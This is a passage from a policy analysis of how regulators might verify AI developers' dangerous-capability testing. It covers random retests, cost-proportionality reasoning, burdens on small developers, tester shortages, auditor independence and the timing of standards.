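That chance is hard to estimate for a single model, but a regulator that ordered regular retests would learn how often they change a decision. If 2 of 20 retests changed a decision, the rate would be about 10%, well above both figures. Even if none of the 20 did, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The regulator would need about 1,000 retests with no changed decisions to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.3%.

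A developer would struggle to refuse a two-week retest for a capability this dangerous, because the duty-holder has to prove gross disproportion. But in a test for petty fraud, if the safeguards would prevent only $200,000 of harm, the same retest would be grossly disproportionate unless it had a better than 15% chance of changing the decision.

The calculation is also useful for deciding when to stop testing. Once the model has scored 55% and the developer has added the safeguards, raising the score to 70% is worth little unless a higher threshold would require further measures. If the outside team had reached only 45%, another week of testing might still be worth paying for.

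### Small developers and scarce testers

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require continuing independent verification only of developers with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI development spending over three years. A $300,000 retest would use up a tenth of a start-up's $3m budget, but it would equal less than an hour of AI development spending for a company at the bill's spending threshold.

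A company's size is a reasonable proxy for the danger of its models while the strongest models cost so much to build. But the *Edwards* test compares the cost of a precaution with the risk, so a lack of money would not exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The company could sometimes skip expensive capability testing by assuming that its model was over the threshold and adding the safeguards. That would not work for a model with public weights, because users could remove the safeguards.

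Many small companies build products on somebody else's model. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026), an opinion post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that better evaluation could make trusted AI cheaper and widen competition. One of its five steps is to tailor evaluations to different companies in the supply chain, according to Analysis Group's *Lee Tiedrich Charts a Path Toward Closing the AI Evaluation Gap* (2026). Under that approach, a company that only added an interface could rely on the original developer's results, while one that trained the model further on hacking tasks would need its own test.

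Shared tools would also reduce costs. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) warns that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind their abilities, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. Taylor established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST and now runs an AI company. A regulator could publish good scaffolds but keep the final tasks secret so that developers could not train models on them.

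A regulator may find it harder to get skilled testers than money. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each model needs three dangerous-capability tests. If repeating each test took a team of four two weeks, repeating all 90 would take 720 person-weeks, or about 16 full-time specialists. Repeating a random third would take between five and six specialists. If the regulator chose which tests to repeat only after developers had submitted their scores, developers would have a reason to do all of them properly.

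The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private market. It also warns about one proposed American framework that would let a developer release its model if the government missed the testing deadline. An understaffed agency would then have little power over releases.

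Private auditors can have conflicts of interest. Many experts hold shares in frontier AI companies, and an auditor paid by the company it audits may worry about getting the next contract. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and the field to find other ways of paying for audits. They also propose legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practices.

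### Acting too early or too late

Recognizing the guidance early could entrench a weak minimum standard and force companies to spend money on methods that later prove useless. It could also shut out foreign competitors, because governments can use technical standards as trade barriers, as Lane notes. Brundage and colleagues support standard criteria for audits but warn against locking in immature practices.

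Delay has drawbacks too. If the regulator waits for a perfect standard before acting, the model in the invented case stays on sale without the promised safeguards. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. Demanding too much proof before regulating can also lead regulators to neglect the risks that are hardest to study.

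Lawmakers are moving at different speeds. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the Illinois legislature has passed a bill requiring independent audits. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* instead ordered a report, due by 1 November 2026, on independent verification, including what it would cost and, if the report favoured it, whether licensing was feasible. ARI (2026), an American AI policy group, wants minimum federal standards that define what counts as an adequate safety framework.

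Hadfield-Menell and Cotra differ in emphasis, but both want governments or companies to produce better evidence about AI risks. Disclosure and random retests would provide such evidence about elicitation. A regulator could require both before testers agree on how many attempts are enough, then use the results to set a budget for the outcome-based floor. It could delay penalties for falling short of that floor until the retests show how often a careful developer would fail it by chance.
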